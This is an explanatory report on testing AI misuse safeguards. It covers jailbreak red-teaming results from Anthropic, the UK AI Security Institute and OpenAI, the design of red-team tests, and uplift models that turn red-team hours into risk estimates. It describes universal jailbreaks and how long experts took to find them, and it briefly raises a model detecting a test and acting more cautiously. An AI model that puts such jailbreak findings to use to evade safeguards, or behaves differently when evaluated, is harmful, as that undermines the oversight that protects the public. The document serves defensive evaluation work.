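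How quickly a developer can fix a safeguard matters as much as how rarely it needs fixing. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 recorded red-team prompts, which it divided by date. It trained a new classifier on variations of the attacks in the first half, and the success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although putting it into service could take days. False positives on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. The later attacks were aimed at the old system by people who hadn't seen the new classifier, so people attacking the new one might succeed more often.

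Later tests revealed weaknesses in using separate classifiers to read the request and the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a classifier that reads both together, then reduced the computation it required by putting a lighter check in front of it. Paid red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight CBRN questions, and the researchers called any attack that succeeded on more than five a high-risk vulnerability. To count as a success, an answer again needed at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

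| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Refusals on real traffic | Added computing cost (original pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 13 | 695,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 0.073% | 100 |
| Combined classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | None in the paid programme | 0.036% | 27.8 |
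| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The production version adds less than a twentieth as much computation as the original and blocks only one in 2,000 queries, so developers can no longer easily argue that strong classifiers are too expensive or annoying to run.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. If that version were as easy to break as the original pair, their 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time, so chance could explain the result. This calculation uses the published counts and assumes that vulnerabilities turn up independently. The evidence of a gain is stronger for the three newer versions together, which had eight vulnerabilities in almost a million queries,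 but it doesn't show that the production version is the most robust of them.

Results depended on who attacked the safeguard. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that this took substantial effort and automated tools. Their claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production version is based on the paid programme.

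They also measured how much a jailbreak can impair the model. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of a set of very hard science questions correctly, but its score fell to 32.3 and 49 per cent under two attacks on the original pair. Such a model would be a poor guide for a novice who can't tell good instructions from bad ones. But because the two scores differed so much, the researchers expected that others could find jailbreaks that impair the model less.

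### What government red-teamers found

The results of a bug bounty depend on who chooses to take part. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) employs its own red team and tests models from several companies, so its results are easier to compare. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they had tested. The jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The loss of quality that Anthropic observed may therefore not be much of an obstacle for a skilled attacker.

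The institute also found that the best safeguards had become much harder to break. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart, on biological misuse. An expert needed about ten minutes to find a public jailbreak and use it on the first system. The second system required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

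Two systems are too few to show a trend, however, and biology is one of the best-defended subjects. Testers often found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of harmful request, and sometimes the model answered without a jailbreak. In a talk published by FAR.AI as *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's red team said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

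More capable models don't necessarily have stronger safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and found that capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of a safeguard mainly to how much work the company puts into it.

The newer public results are mostly about cyberattacks, and they don't show that the time needed to develop a universal jailbreak has kept rising. The Decoder reported that the institute's testers took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, even when the model was carrying out multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version, so neither the institute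 nor the public could tell how much the updates had helped.

The next model, GPT-5.6, did no better. Citing OpenAI's system card, the security vendor Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model apparently kept all of its hacking ability. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

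FAR.AI's results for the same model look much better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 yielded a universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000. The cost of breaking the four models FAR.AI tested varied more than a hundredfold. Both sets of results for GPT-5.6 could be right, because FAR.AI tested the model after OpenAI had blocked the attacks found before launch, and the two teams may differ in skill, methods and access. But the disagreement is a good reason to treat each figure as the cost to one team at one time, rather than as the cost of breaking GPT-5.6 in general.

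### What the newest system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both a fixed test and an adaptive one. The fixed test uses prompts that automated attackers generated to jailbreak earlier models. Astra refused a high share of them, while its predecessors did worse. OpenAI points out that this is expected, because the prompts were aimed at those older models. The test therefore favors any newer model and doesn't measure how well Astra would resist prompts aimed at it. OpenAI partly addresses this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it did not use in training.

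In the adaptive test, attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI gives them n attempts, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measures the effect of repetition directly, without assuming that attempts are independent. Astra again faced attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training, and it did better than earlier models.

In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 36 per cent for Astra and 93 per cent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but 36 per cent is still high for a model that OpenAI rates as its first with critical cyber capabilities. However, the system card's jailbreak tests cover only Astra's own refusals, and users of the released product also have to get past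 classifiers.

Anthropic's recent cards put more weight on the severity of jailbreaks, so its finding of no critical-severity jailbreaks for Claude Opus 5.5 is hard to compare with AISI's figures in hours or OpenAI's percentages. False alarms are a separate problem. For Opus 5, the model before Opus 5.5, *Claude Opus 5* by the blogger thezvi reports that safety classifiers triggered on 5 per cent of one benchmark, down from 42 per cent, with little change in measures of robustness. Later versions of the Constitutional Classifiers likewise blocked fewer legitimate requests without becoming noticeably easier to break.

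### Always breakable, or costly enough to break?

AISI has found a way past every safeguard it has reported testing, so no developer can credibly claim that its safeguards are unbreakable. But a safeguard may not need to be unbreakable, because most would-be attackers will fail if breaking it takes enough skill and time.

Anthropic's case for ASL-3 rests on the second reading. When it set the standard, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. Anthropic aimed to end this, and the shift from a public jailbreak that works in ten minutes to a new one that takes an expert seven hours suggests real progress. An amateur who can only copy methods from the internet is much worse off than before.

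Anthropic's threat model assumes that a weapons project would take weeks or months, so an attacker could easily spare seven hours, or even fifty, to break the safeguard. Few people have the skill to use that time well, and this protects the public. That protection could weaken because research on adaptive attacks is starting to automate the work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

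Attackers also need to find a universal jailbreak only once, because other people can then use it with much less effort until the developer closes it. Anthropic expects highly effective public ones to be available for no more than about one day in every five to ten. This forecast is based partly on how quickly Anthropic can retrain its classifiers, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks that their discoverers keep private. Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to find or buy a private one well before bug hunters find it. To test that belief, outsiders would need to know how long real jailbreaks stayed open before Anthropic noticed them.

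The argument that safeguards help by raising the effort and skill needed for misuse is weakest in cybersecurity. A professional hacker may already have many of a red-teamer's skills, which a novice who wants a biological weapon probably lacks. AISI's testers needed no more than six hours of expert work to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, which is an ordinary day's work for a professional hacker.

Even where the argument for a safeguard holds, the safeguard may only delay misuse. Building a model with a given capability gets cheaper every year, and developers can't enforce safeguards on open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify the weights. The UK AI Security Institute therefore makes the more modest claim that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, which gives governments time to prepare.

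## How should a red-team test be designed?

The design of a red-team test matters most when a developer wants to rely on the fact that nobody broke the safeguard. A jailbreak proves that a safeguard has a weakness even if the test was poor, but testers who find nothing may have lacked skill, time, access or a reason to try. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that red teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws, so a clean result doesn't imply a low risk.

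### Five steps from requirement to decision

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in February 2025, set out a five-step plan, with a template of questions for developers to answer.

The developer first turns its usage policy into a requirement for the safeguards. If the policy forbids using the model for malicious cyberattacks, for example, the safeguards must prevent users from doing so. The AI Security Institute advises developers to also state which threat actors they have in mind and what assumptions they are making.

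In the second step, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting harmful help, access safeguards prevent some people from using the model, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two types effective over time. The plan does not cover protection against theft of the model.

The third step is to gather evidence, which can include red-teaming of all the safeguards together or of single components, fixed tests, and automated attacks. The institute wants third parties either to gather this evidence or to assess the developer's. The fourth step is to schedule repeat assessments, since new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate at launch. In the fifth step, the developer writes a justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. The institute suggests sending this justification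 to outsiders for criticism and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

Much of the plan's value comes from having developers write the requirement first, so they can't look at the results and then choose a standard that their safeguards happen to meet. But the plan is meant to work for any threat model, so each developer has to define its own adversary and set its own numbers.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through the plan for an imaginary developer. The adversary is a novice who acts alone, has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Most of the design choices follow from that description.

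### Requests that represent the route to harm

Specialists in the threat model write the harmful requests that testers will try to get answered. The requests should cover each stage of the route to harm, roughly in proportion to how much help a malicious user would need with it. If 30 of 40 requests concern a stage that textbooks explain, a tester can score 75 per cent without getting help on anything difficult.

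Some kinds of misuse can be carried out in too many ways to test them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing requests that are unusually easy to get answered or unusually close to legitimate work, because testers who fail on these would probably fail on the rest. The developer has to support this assumption with data or expert judgement. Whoever writes the requests should also keep them from the team that builds the safeguards, which could otherwise tune the safeguards to the test.

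Testers may attempt the requests in any order and start with the easiest. This errs towards overstating the risk, because real attackers need particular answers at particular stages. A developer can make the test more realistic by scoring testers on their weakest category. That would have helped with Anthropic's paid programme, where some questions were far easier than others.

The instructions given to testers can also change the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. They gave the 45 versions to the same AI attacker and ran 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Naming the harm very broadly or very precisely produced more successful attacks than an intermediate description. Including examples in the instructions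 was associated with more successful attacks, while explicitly defining the harm was associated with fewer.

The attacker in those experiments was a language model, so the same pattern may not hold for people. The effect is still large enough to justify publishing the instructions with the results, as Feffer and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, two developers could report different success rates for equally strong safeguards because one wrote better instructions.

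### Testers who outmatch the adversary

If the testers are at least as skilled, well resourced and well informed as the assumed adversary, their failure suggests that the adversary would fail too. In an example where the adversary is a novice, Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of getting past safeguards. The contractors may use anything a novice could, including other AI models, published jailbreaks and a cash budget. If the developer plans to describe its safeguards publicly at launch, the testers need that description beforehand.

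This reasoning works for a novice because developers can easily hire someone better at breaking safeguards. They can't easily hire a team that outmatches a state's intelligence service, so the same test would give little evidence of whether the safeguards would stop that adversary. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI laboratories from intruders, proposes that specifications for red teams state the depth of expertise, team size, duration and starting access. Those details would also help a reader judge which adversaries a misuse test covers.

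Testers also need a reason to succeed. Clymer and colleagues pay contractors a flat wage plus a bonus that grows the more requests they get answered and the faster they do it. The contractors own no shares in the developer and gain nothing from the model's release. To keep them from getting bored and making less effort, the developer drops those who do much worse than the others.

In the 228 red-teaming exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the time available ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. A half-hour session can reveal a weak safeguard, but it can't show that a safeguard would withstand someone willing to spend two weeks on it. The first complete success in Anthropic's public challenge came on the sixth day, which shows how much a deadline can matter. Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue for months after release, with testers free to look for jailbreaks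 that others have found and shared.

### Answers graded against the unguarded model

Graders compare each answer with one from the same model without safeguards, as in Anthropic's tests. The score runs from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model gives without safeguards. Without that baseline, a developer could credit its safeguards for an unhelpful answer that was due only to the model's lack of knowledge.

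Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to handle feedback. In the most realistic, testers don't know the right answer and lose points for each wrong submission, much as a real attacker would lose time by following bad instructions. In the second, which they use in their example, testers can submit without penalty at most once every five minutes. In the most conservative, testers know the answer from the start and only have to make the model produce it.

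The third option solves a problem that grows with repeated testing, although it sounds artificial. Testers who have already had a request answered know what a good answer looks like, so they are no longer in a novice's position. Giving everyone the answer at least makes the test consistent, as long as the developer stops testers from feeding the answer to the model and asking for it back.

### Safeguards no stronger than the released ones

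The safeguards in the test should be no stronger than those that users will face. The prototype in Anthropic's paid programme fell well short of this standard because it refused too much ordinary traffic to be a usable product. If a developer loosens a classifier after the test to reduce false positives, the results no longer apply to the product.

Training the system on the testers' inputs can inflate the test result, as repeated refinement may have done for the nuclear classifier. Clymer and colleagues therefore allow such training only if the released system would be retrained in the same way. Their hypothetical developer retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so the test includes that retraining.

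A tester with a working jailbreak could get every request answered before the nightly update, whereas the novice in the threat model can use only about three answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the safeguards whenever a tester has had three requests answered. Clymer and colleagues call this change conservative, based on expert judgement about those three answers. But it is conservative only if later questions depend on the results of earlier work. Someone who could write out every question in advance would benefit from getting all the answers on the first day, and the extra updates would then make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

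In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned their accounts and adds a fixed amount of time to their total, but lets them keep working. The added time counts against testers, so they still try to avoid detection. If the developer actually banned them, they would spend much of their paid time opening new accounts, and the results would depend heavily on who happened to get caught.

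A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and that gives the amount to add. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use. The test needs repeating only if the identity checks change. AI Security Institute researchers, who co-wrote the paper, say that evaluating all the safeguards at once is often difficult, so developers can test components separately and combine the results. The experts' adjustment is the weak point because nobody can directly observe how quickly a criminal would replace an account.

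### Why Google DeepMind gives its red team an advantage

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind would test its safeguards. The developer first writes an argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It then identifies the assumptions the argument depends on, such as that a classifier detects questions about a specific step in making a weapon. Testers look for cases where an assumption fails. If they find any, the developer decides whether the argument still holds or the safeguards need more work.

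These "misuse stress tests" look for mistakes in an argument, whereas Clymer and colleagues measure hours of effort. The two methods complement each other, because the hours mean little if an assumption behind them is false. Stress testing also makes it harder to overlook a route to the model. Shah and colleagues list three: the ordinary interface, the interface through which customers train a model further on their own data, and theft of the weights. A test of the ordinary interface alone would miss the other two.

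A bad actor may put in far more effort than any red team, so Shah and colleagues give testers extra advantages to compensate. The developer might give testers a full description of the safeguards or loosen the thresholds at which the safeguards respond. If testers still fail, that is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than an ordinary test of the same length would provide. If they succeed, the developer still has to find out whether someone without the advantages could. Nobody has established how many hours of an attacker's effort a full description can replace, so the advantages may compensate too little or too much.

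Shah and colleagues also separate the testers from the people who build the safeguards, and would accept either a separate team of experts inside the company or outside partners. An engineer who didn't think of an attack while designing a classifier probably won't think of it while testing the classifier either. Both options reduce the risk that testers will miss the same attacks as the builders, but internal experts still depend on the company for their careers, which makes them less independent than outside partners.

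### Staff, contractors, bounty hunters and automated attackers

A company's own staff can start early, examine the system from the inside and retest it the same day. They are good at finding flaws before release, and a jailbreak they find is as valid as any other. Their failure to find one is less convincing evidence that the system is safe, since they may own shares in the company or want the launch to go ahead. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming inside organisations, one participant said, "They want the blue team to win," referring to the side that defends the system.

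Contractors are the best source for an estimate of how many hours it takes to defeat the safeguards, because the developer can choose them for skill, give them all the same conditions and record their time. They are expensive, so developers seldom hire many, and a small group may share the same habits. A firm that hopes for repeat business also has a reason not to embarrass its client, and a large bonus for defeating the safeguards only partly offsets this.

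Bug bounties reach people the developer would not have thought to hire, and they can run for as long as the model is available. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute think bounties could help with safeguards as vulnerability disclosure does with ordinary software. But unless participants log their hours, it is hard to tell whether a bounty received no reports because hundreds of capable people tried and failed or because nobody thought the prize was worth the effort.

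The rules of a bounty can also discourage people from taking part. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave describes the programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear outputs. Researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement, the company grades their reports against criteria they can't see, and they may not publish without its consent. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in better terms. Some of the restrictions are hard to avoid with weapons-related material, but together they probably narrow the pool of participants, and a broad pool is the main reason to run a bounty.

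Automated attackers are cheap and repeatable, so they are the best way to check whether a new version of a safeguard is weaker than the last, but they are a poor substitute for inventive people. In experiments by Feffer and colleagues, the attack prompts failed as first written, and the researchers got results only after adding a program that revised the prompts automatically. A developer that had stopped at the first attempt could have reported that all five models were robust. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's red team uses both people and automation.

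A sensible order is to run automated attacks on every version, have staff test the safeguards during development, hire contractors to test them before release, and offer a bounty afterwards. If the budget covers only one of these and the test has to support a claim about a determined novice, the developer should choose the contractors.

### When the test material is itself dangerous

Nuclear and biological tests can reveal dangerous information at almost every stage. A realistic set of requests shows which steps specialists consider important. Grading is riskier, because telling a tester that an answer is correct confirms that it would work. The most conservative grading method gives testers the right answers in advance. In these domains, that would mean giving weapons information to people hired for their skill at extracting it.

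One solution is to use testers with security clearance, as when staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude. They can write real requests and recognise a correct answer. But there are few of them, and people who know weapons may not be good at breaking AI safeguards, so if they fail to get an answer, the reason could be weak prompting rather than a strong safeguard. Outsiders also learn little from the results. The UK AI Security Institute says that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, but it can't publish its full methods because the work is sensitive.

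Cleared testers usually need a secure environment where requests and answers can't leak. The test's realism depends on how much of the product the developer can reproduce there. The model and its classifiers may be easy to install, but account checks, human reviewers and nightly updates may be missing. A test without them covers only the model and classifiers.

The third solution is a stand-in task, a harmless request that the safeguards treat as dangerous. Shah and colleagues call success at such a task "proxy harm". Any tester can attempt it, and the developer can publish the result. The task's value depends on whether the safeguards protect the stand-in exactly as well as the real subject. Clymer and colleagues want developers to justify that assumption, for example by showing that they trained the safeguards equally thoroughly on both. An invented subject may be easier for a classifier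 to recognise because it has a distinctive vocabulary, or harder because the classifier was trained on fewer examples of it. Testers may also find a stand-in's answers on the internet, so a correct submission doesn't prove that the model supplied it.

Combining the methods removes some of these weaknesses. A large group of ordinary testers can look for jailbreaks on the stand-in, and a few cleared specialists can then try the successful ones on real requests. The specialists no longer need to be good at breaking safeguards, and the developer learns whether those jailbreaks carry over. Testing on the stand-in won't find jailbreaks that work only on the real subject, so the specialists should also spend some time on their own attempts.

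### A specification for the bakery

The bakery from the earlier example wants to release a new assistant that knows the recipe for the house cake. It has trained the assistant to decline questions about the recipe, added a classifier and arranged to ban suspicious accounts. It doesn't want thirty testers to learn the recipe, so it teaches the assistant a second, invented recipe and protects that one with the same safeguards. Before the test begins, it writes down the following:

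| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| Requirement | A home baker with £500 and three weeks must not be able to get a usable recipe with less than 40 hours' work |
| Safeguards | The versions and settings planned for release, with simulated bans |
| Requests | 24 questions about the invented cake: 8 on ingredients, 8 on mixing, 4 on baking and 4 on the filling. Pastry chefs write them and keep them from the safeguards team |
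| Testers | 30 contractors who have broken other assistants, own no shares in the bakery and work separately |
| Resources | £500 each, the internet, and everything the bakery will publish about its safeguards |
| Pay | £40 an hour, plus £5,000 for success |
| Time | Up to 40 hours each over three weeks |
| Grading | Chefs compare each answer with the unguarded assistant's. It counts if it has at least 80 per cent of the useful detail |
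| Success | Answers that count for at least three-quarters of the questions in every group |
| Updates | Every night, or after a tester gets four answers that count, the most a home baker could try out in a day |
| Bans | 4 hours added for each, based on a separate test of the sign-up checks |
| Pass mark | No tester succeeds in under 40 hours, including time added for bans |
| Real recipe | The head baker tries every successful method on the house cake |
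| After release | A bounty, and a new test with new questions every three months |

A clean result supports a stronger claim when more testers have tried and failed. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − r)ⁿ, the formula behind the rule of three, where r is the share of such testers who could succeed and n is the number who tried. If thirty testers fail, the bakery can claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in ten testers of this kind would succeed. If only ten try and fail, it can claim only that fewer than about 26 per cent would. The bakery could describe either result as "no successful attacks", so it has an obvious incentive to run the smaller test, which costs £16,000 in wages, while the larger one costs up to £48,000.

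The calculation treats each tester as a separate attacker, but a real attacker could publish a method for others to copy. The bakery should therefore fix any flaw that lets a tester succeed, even if the safeguard meets the pass mark. It also hires three more testers and gives them a full description of the safeguards and a looser classifier. It reports their results separately because they aren't testing the product as released.

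Suppose one of the 30 contractors succeeds after 34 hours and has triggered two bans. At an estimated 4 hours per ban, the total is 42 hours and the safeguard passes. If the estimate from the sign-up test had been 2 hours per ban, the total would be 38 and the safeguard would fail, even though the contractor did the same work. Because the verdict depends on this estimate about account checks, the bakery should publish the 34 hours, the two bans and the 4-hour estimate with the verdict.

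## How does a red-team result become an estimate of risk?

A red-team test produces a time in hours, such as the bakery's 42. Whether 42 hours is enough depends on how long attackers are willing to work, how much the AI model would help them, and how often they would succeed without it. Clymer and colleagues combine these in an uplift model, which estimates how much harm per year a safeguarded AI model adds to the harm people would cause anyway.

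They don't think every safeguard needs an uplift model. If getting an answer out of the AI model takes more time than the answer saves, experts can see that without a calculation. The uplift model is for less obvious cases.

### From hours of effort to a chance of success

For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent evading the safeguards. It adds the time for simulated bans, merges the testers' curves into one and extends that curve beyond the end of the test. The extended part is a forecast because a three-week test contains no data about the tenth week.

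Two more curves describe the attackers. One gives the chance that an attempt succeeds, depending on how long the attacker works on it. The other gives the share of attackers who would keep going for each length of time. The developer multiplies the two at each length of time and adds up the results to get the average chance of success per attempt. The developer repeats this calculation for attackers without the model, with the pre-mitigation model, and with the safeguarded model.

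| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts |
| t | Time that an attacker spends on an attempt | – |
| f(t) | How common each length of attempt is (a probability density) | Experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the model | Experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the pre-mitigation model | Experts, using capability evaluations |
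| Q | Harmful requests that a novice makes per week with the pre-mitigation model | Experts, using capability evaluations |
| r | Number of requests the attacker has had answered | – |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, which varies between attackers | Red-team test |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with the safeguarded model | Calculated |

The risk R in each situation is the expected damage per year, and the integral runs over all lengths of attempt from zero upwards:

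R(none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(pre) = aD ∫ p_pre(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The uplift U of the safeguarded model is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it:

U = R(post) − R(none)

The red-team result enters through p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker needs time r/Q to make r requests and use the answers. The safeguards add E(r) to that time. An attacker who spends r/Q + E(r) with the safeguarded model has the same chance of success as one who spends r/Q with the unguarded model.

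The paper's second equation, for R(none), appears to contain a misprint: it uses p_pre where the paper's definitions require p_none. As printed, it would make the uplift zero or negative for every model, however dangerous, because safeguards can only delay an attacker and p_post is therefore never higher than p_pre. The formulas above use p_none.

### A worked example

Suppose that attempts last 4, 12 or 26 weeks. All the numbers in this example are invented.

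| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Chance without AI | Chance with the pre-mitigation model | Chance with the safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.7 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| 26 weeks | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.011 |
| Average per attempt | | 0.0012 | 0.0077 | 0.0017 |
| Uplift per attempt | | | 0.0065 | 0.0005 |

With only three lengths of attempt, the integral becomes a sum. Without AI, the average chance is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.010, or 0.0012. The pre-mitigation model raises it to 0.0077, an uplift of 0.0065.

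The safeguards in this example double the time an attacker needs. Someone who works for 12 weeks gets only as far as they would have in six weeks without safeguards, so their chance of success is 0.003. If novices make 15 requests a week, six weeks of work takes 90 requests, and evading the safeguards takes another six weeks, or 2 hours 40 minutes per request at 40 hours a week. The safeguards reduce the average chance of success to 0.0017 and the uplift to 0.0005, less than a tenth of what it would be without them.

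To get a yearly figure, the developer multiplies the uplift by the number of attempts per year and the average damage per success. With ten attempts a year and an average of 10,000 deaths per success, the pre-mitigation model would add 650 expected deaths a year and the safeguarded model 50. The developer compares the 50 with a threshold it set beforehand. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak that makes evasion effortless, E(r) drops to zero and the uplift returns to 0.0065, which brings the estimate back to 650 deaths a year.

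Many tests report how many hours it takes to find a universal jailbreak, but this can be a poor guide to the uplift. Suppose a jailbreak takes 50 hours to find, the average for the four who succeeded in Anthropic's public challenge, and then works on every request with no further effort. The attacker loses only a week and a quarter of work. If the chances in the example rise linearly between the known points, the uplift is about 0.0054, not much lower than with no safeguards. The safeguards in the example protected the public by making attackers spend time on every request.

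There is some evidence that later answers still take effort. In the public challenge, people who had already answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours of active work for the last one, according to Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards report. A developer that stops timing at the first universal jailbreak would miss this, so tests should also record how long each later answer takes.

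### The claims that make up the safety case

The uplift estimate is one part of the safety case, whose top claim is that the model doesn't raise the risk of a given class of harm above the threshold. Three other claims support the top claim.

- The model could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along the route to harm that the developer tested.
- On that route, the risk stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures. For this to hold, the tests and the uplift model must give a cautious estimate of the risk a month ahead, the estimate must be below the threshold, and the developer must be able to correct a problem within a month.
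- The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the model is available.

Each claim needs its own evidence, so a critic can accept the red-team results and still reject the argument. For example, the first claim would fail if the model could also help a skilled team, even if its safeguards held up well against novices. The developer must also argue that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. If the model detected the test and behaved more cautiously, the safeguards would look stronger than they are.

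The evidence for some claims is quite detailed. For example, the developer can point to the testers' records, pay and resources to show that the red team outmatches a novice. The evidence for the uplift model is much thinner, as Clymer and colleagues list only "expert assessment" for its assumptions and inputs.

### How good are the experts' guesses?

Only one of the seven inputs to the calculation, E(r), comes directly from the red team. Experts estimate the other six, which is common practice. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also uses expert estimates to connect a model's capabilities to levels of risk, and cites the nuclear power industry as a precedent. But experts have little to base their estimates on for rare catastrophes.

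The best substitute is an experiment that compares people with and without access to AI. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that such trials are increasingly cited in deployment decisions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from mid-2025. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial came close to comparing p_none with p_pre.

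For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that model the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Hong and colleagues had planned the trial expecting 40.4 per cent to succeed with AI and 18.8 per cent without it. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

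The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. People with AI did get further through the tasks, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, so counting only complete successes probably misses some of the benefit.

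In the worked example, the average chance without AI was 0.0012. If the pre-mitigation model multiplied it by 1.42, the uplift would be 0.0005, the same as in the example for the model with safeguards. At the ends of the interval, the uplift would be −0.0003 or 0.0019. The eight-week trial with 153 people therefore doesn't settle whether the uplift is positive, let alone how many safeguards it justifies. A real project also involves many tasks, so a small benefit on each could add up to a large one.

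The trial can't serve as an upper limit for today's models either. Its models are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn that its results may be unsuitable for estimating worst-case risk. The trial also left out part of the difficulty, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to obtain materials. On tasks done entirely on a computer, AI has helped people with limited training perform at or above expert level, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). An expert who used those results to estimate p_pre would get a much higher curve than one who used the laboratory trial.

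The trial also provided a rare check on experts' forecasts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict its results. The median forecast was that 27 per cent would complete the core tasks with AI, about five times the true figure. The virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40 per cent, while superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, had a median of 16 per cent. The groups were small and this was only one trial, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But the virologists' error matters because a developer would naturally look for virologists when choosing its threat model experts.

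Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 specialists when AI would match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems in a written test. Most expected it after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025. The median specialist thought this capability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. Experts expected AI to pass a written test later than it did but overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory, so a developer can't correct their estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction.

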